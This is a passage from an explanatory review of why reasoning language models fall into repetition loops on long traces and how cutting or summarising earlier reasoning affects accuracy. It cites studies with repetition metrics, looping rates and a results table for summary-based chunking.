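$$\frac{\sum_{g:\,c_g>1}(c_g-1)}{\sum_g c_g}$$

A score of 0.6 means that 60% of the four-token sequences had already appeared. Across six sets of questions in many languages, the score tended to rise with the average number of thinking tokens. Qwen3.5-4B exceeded 0.6 on one set when the researchers made it reason in the language of the question. In many of its traces, the model got stuck in a loop and never recovered, which Mofakhami and colleagues call "doomlooping".

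Longer texts repeat more short sequences even when nothing is wrong, so the researchers averaged the repetition score over stretches of 1,024 tokens. This does not settle whether length causes repetition or repetition causes length. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that a loop makes a trace long. It found that every repetition measure it tried was a proxy for length, so it instead compared each trace's length with the typical length for the same question.

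Whether a model loops depends on the model as well as on the trace so far. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a trace as looping if a sequence of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. When the most probable token was always chosen, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to competition mathematics problems, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose traces it was trained on, looped in only 4%. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. In one example, the researchers gave the larger model the small model's trace up to the point where the loop began. The larger model made progress without looping, so the earlier text had not made a loop inevitable.

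Pipis and colleagues attribute such loops to imperfect learning. Suppose the training examples take a useful next step 70% of the time and repeat an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the useful step from four other plausible ones, it splits the 70% five ways and gives each 14%. Repeating the fact is then the most probable choice. Picking tokens more randomly reduced loops, but the small model's traces were still much longer than its teacher's. Each repetition also raises the probability that the model will repeat the same text again.

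Long text may matter more for loops of repeated numbers than for loops of repeated statements. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that number loops typically occur in tasks that require a long written-out result and fill up the context, while statement loops more often begin when the model gets stuck on a problem.

### Summaries, fixed-size pieces and what they lose

If old reasoning does harm, the obvious remedy is to remove it. One way is to have the model reason in fixed-size pieces, restarting after each one with only the question and a small amount of carried-over text. Cao and Xie compared several versions of this method, all of which carried over at most 256 tokens, on their 64 multiplications.

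| What the model keeps after each cut | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| The first 100 and the last 156 tokens | 70.7% |
| An untrained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| A trained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact statement of progress and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

The untrained summaries did no better than copying the end of the trace. Only 51.8% of them stated which problems were finished, compared with 90.0% of the trained ones. In one case, the untrained summary described the current multiplication as if it were the whole task, and the model solved that multiplication and stopped.

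To train the summariser, Cao and Xie first recorded how the reasoning model continued when given the whole of a short trace. They then rewarded summaries that made the same continuations about as probable as the full trace had. This method needs no correct answers or stronger teacher model. A simple version of the reward gave high scores to summaries that copied the end of the trace, so they gave more weight to tokens in the continuation that were hard to predict from the end alone.

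They also tested this method on mathematics problems and logic puzzles, using reasoning models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, it beat uncut reasoning in all nine comparisons, by up to 7.7 points. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was 10 points on 90 competition problems. The gain may be smaller for larger models that handle long traces better.

Cutting the earlier text is ideal for the multiplications and the running total because the model needs almost nothing from it. Sinha and colleagues found that models could continue the running total for longer if they saw only the most recent turns, since the latest total contains everything needed for the next one. Cutting would work badly for Serval's ledger because a list of nearly 400 old codes would not fit into 256 tokens. The model would lose most of the codes and could no longer recognise many duplicates.

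Summaries can also preserve mistakes. If a summary contains a wrong count and the original lines are gone, the model can't check the count, and Serval's experiment suggests that it would continue from the wrong number. Deleting a failed attempt without a note may lead the model to try the same thing again. Both risks are inferences from how these methods work, and the experiments did not measure how often either happens.

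### Traces longer than those in training

Reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model by rewarding right answers, using traces of limited length. When the model writes a longer trace, it has to generalise to that length. The longer trace contains distances between tokens that this training did not cover, and probably more near-copies and failed attempts. We can reasonably expect errors in such traces, but none of these studies trains the same model with different length limits and compares its traces just within and beyond them. The decline over 64 multiplications, for example, could come from unfamiliar length, dilution or a tendency to lose track of the list.

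The closest controlled results come from the small models that used signposts and value changes. They show that how a model writes its steps can determine whether it still works at up to twice the training length. However, these models learned from complete example traces rather than through reinforcement learning.

Training on long sequences does not guarantee orderly traces, even within the training length. Mofakhami and colleagues trained a model on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, the same limit they give for Qwen3.5-4B, and their model repeated itself much less than Qwen3.5-4B did.

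Reasoning in short pieces partly avoids the problem of long inputs. Cao and Xie trained their summariser on 4,096-token traces, and it still helped when the total reasoning reached 128,000 tokens, because the reasoning model never had to read the whole trace at once.
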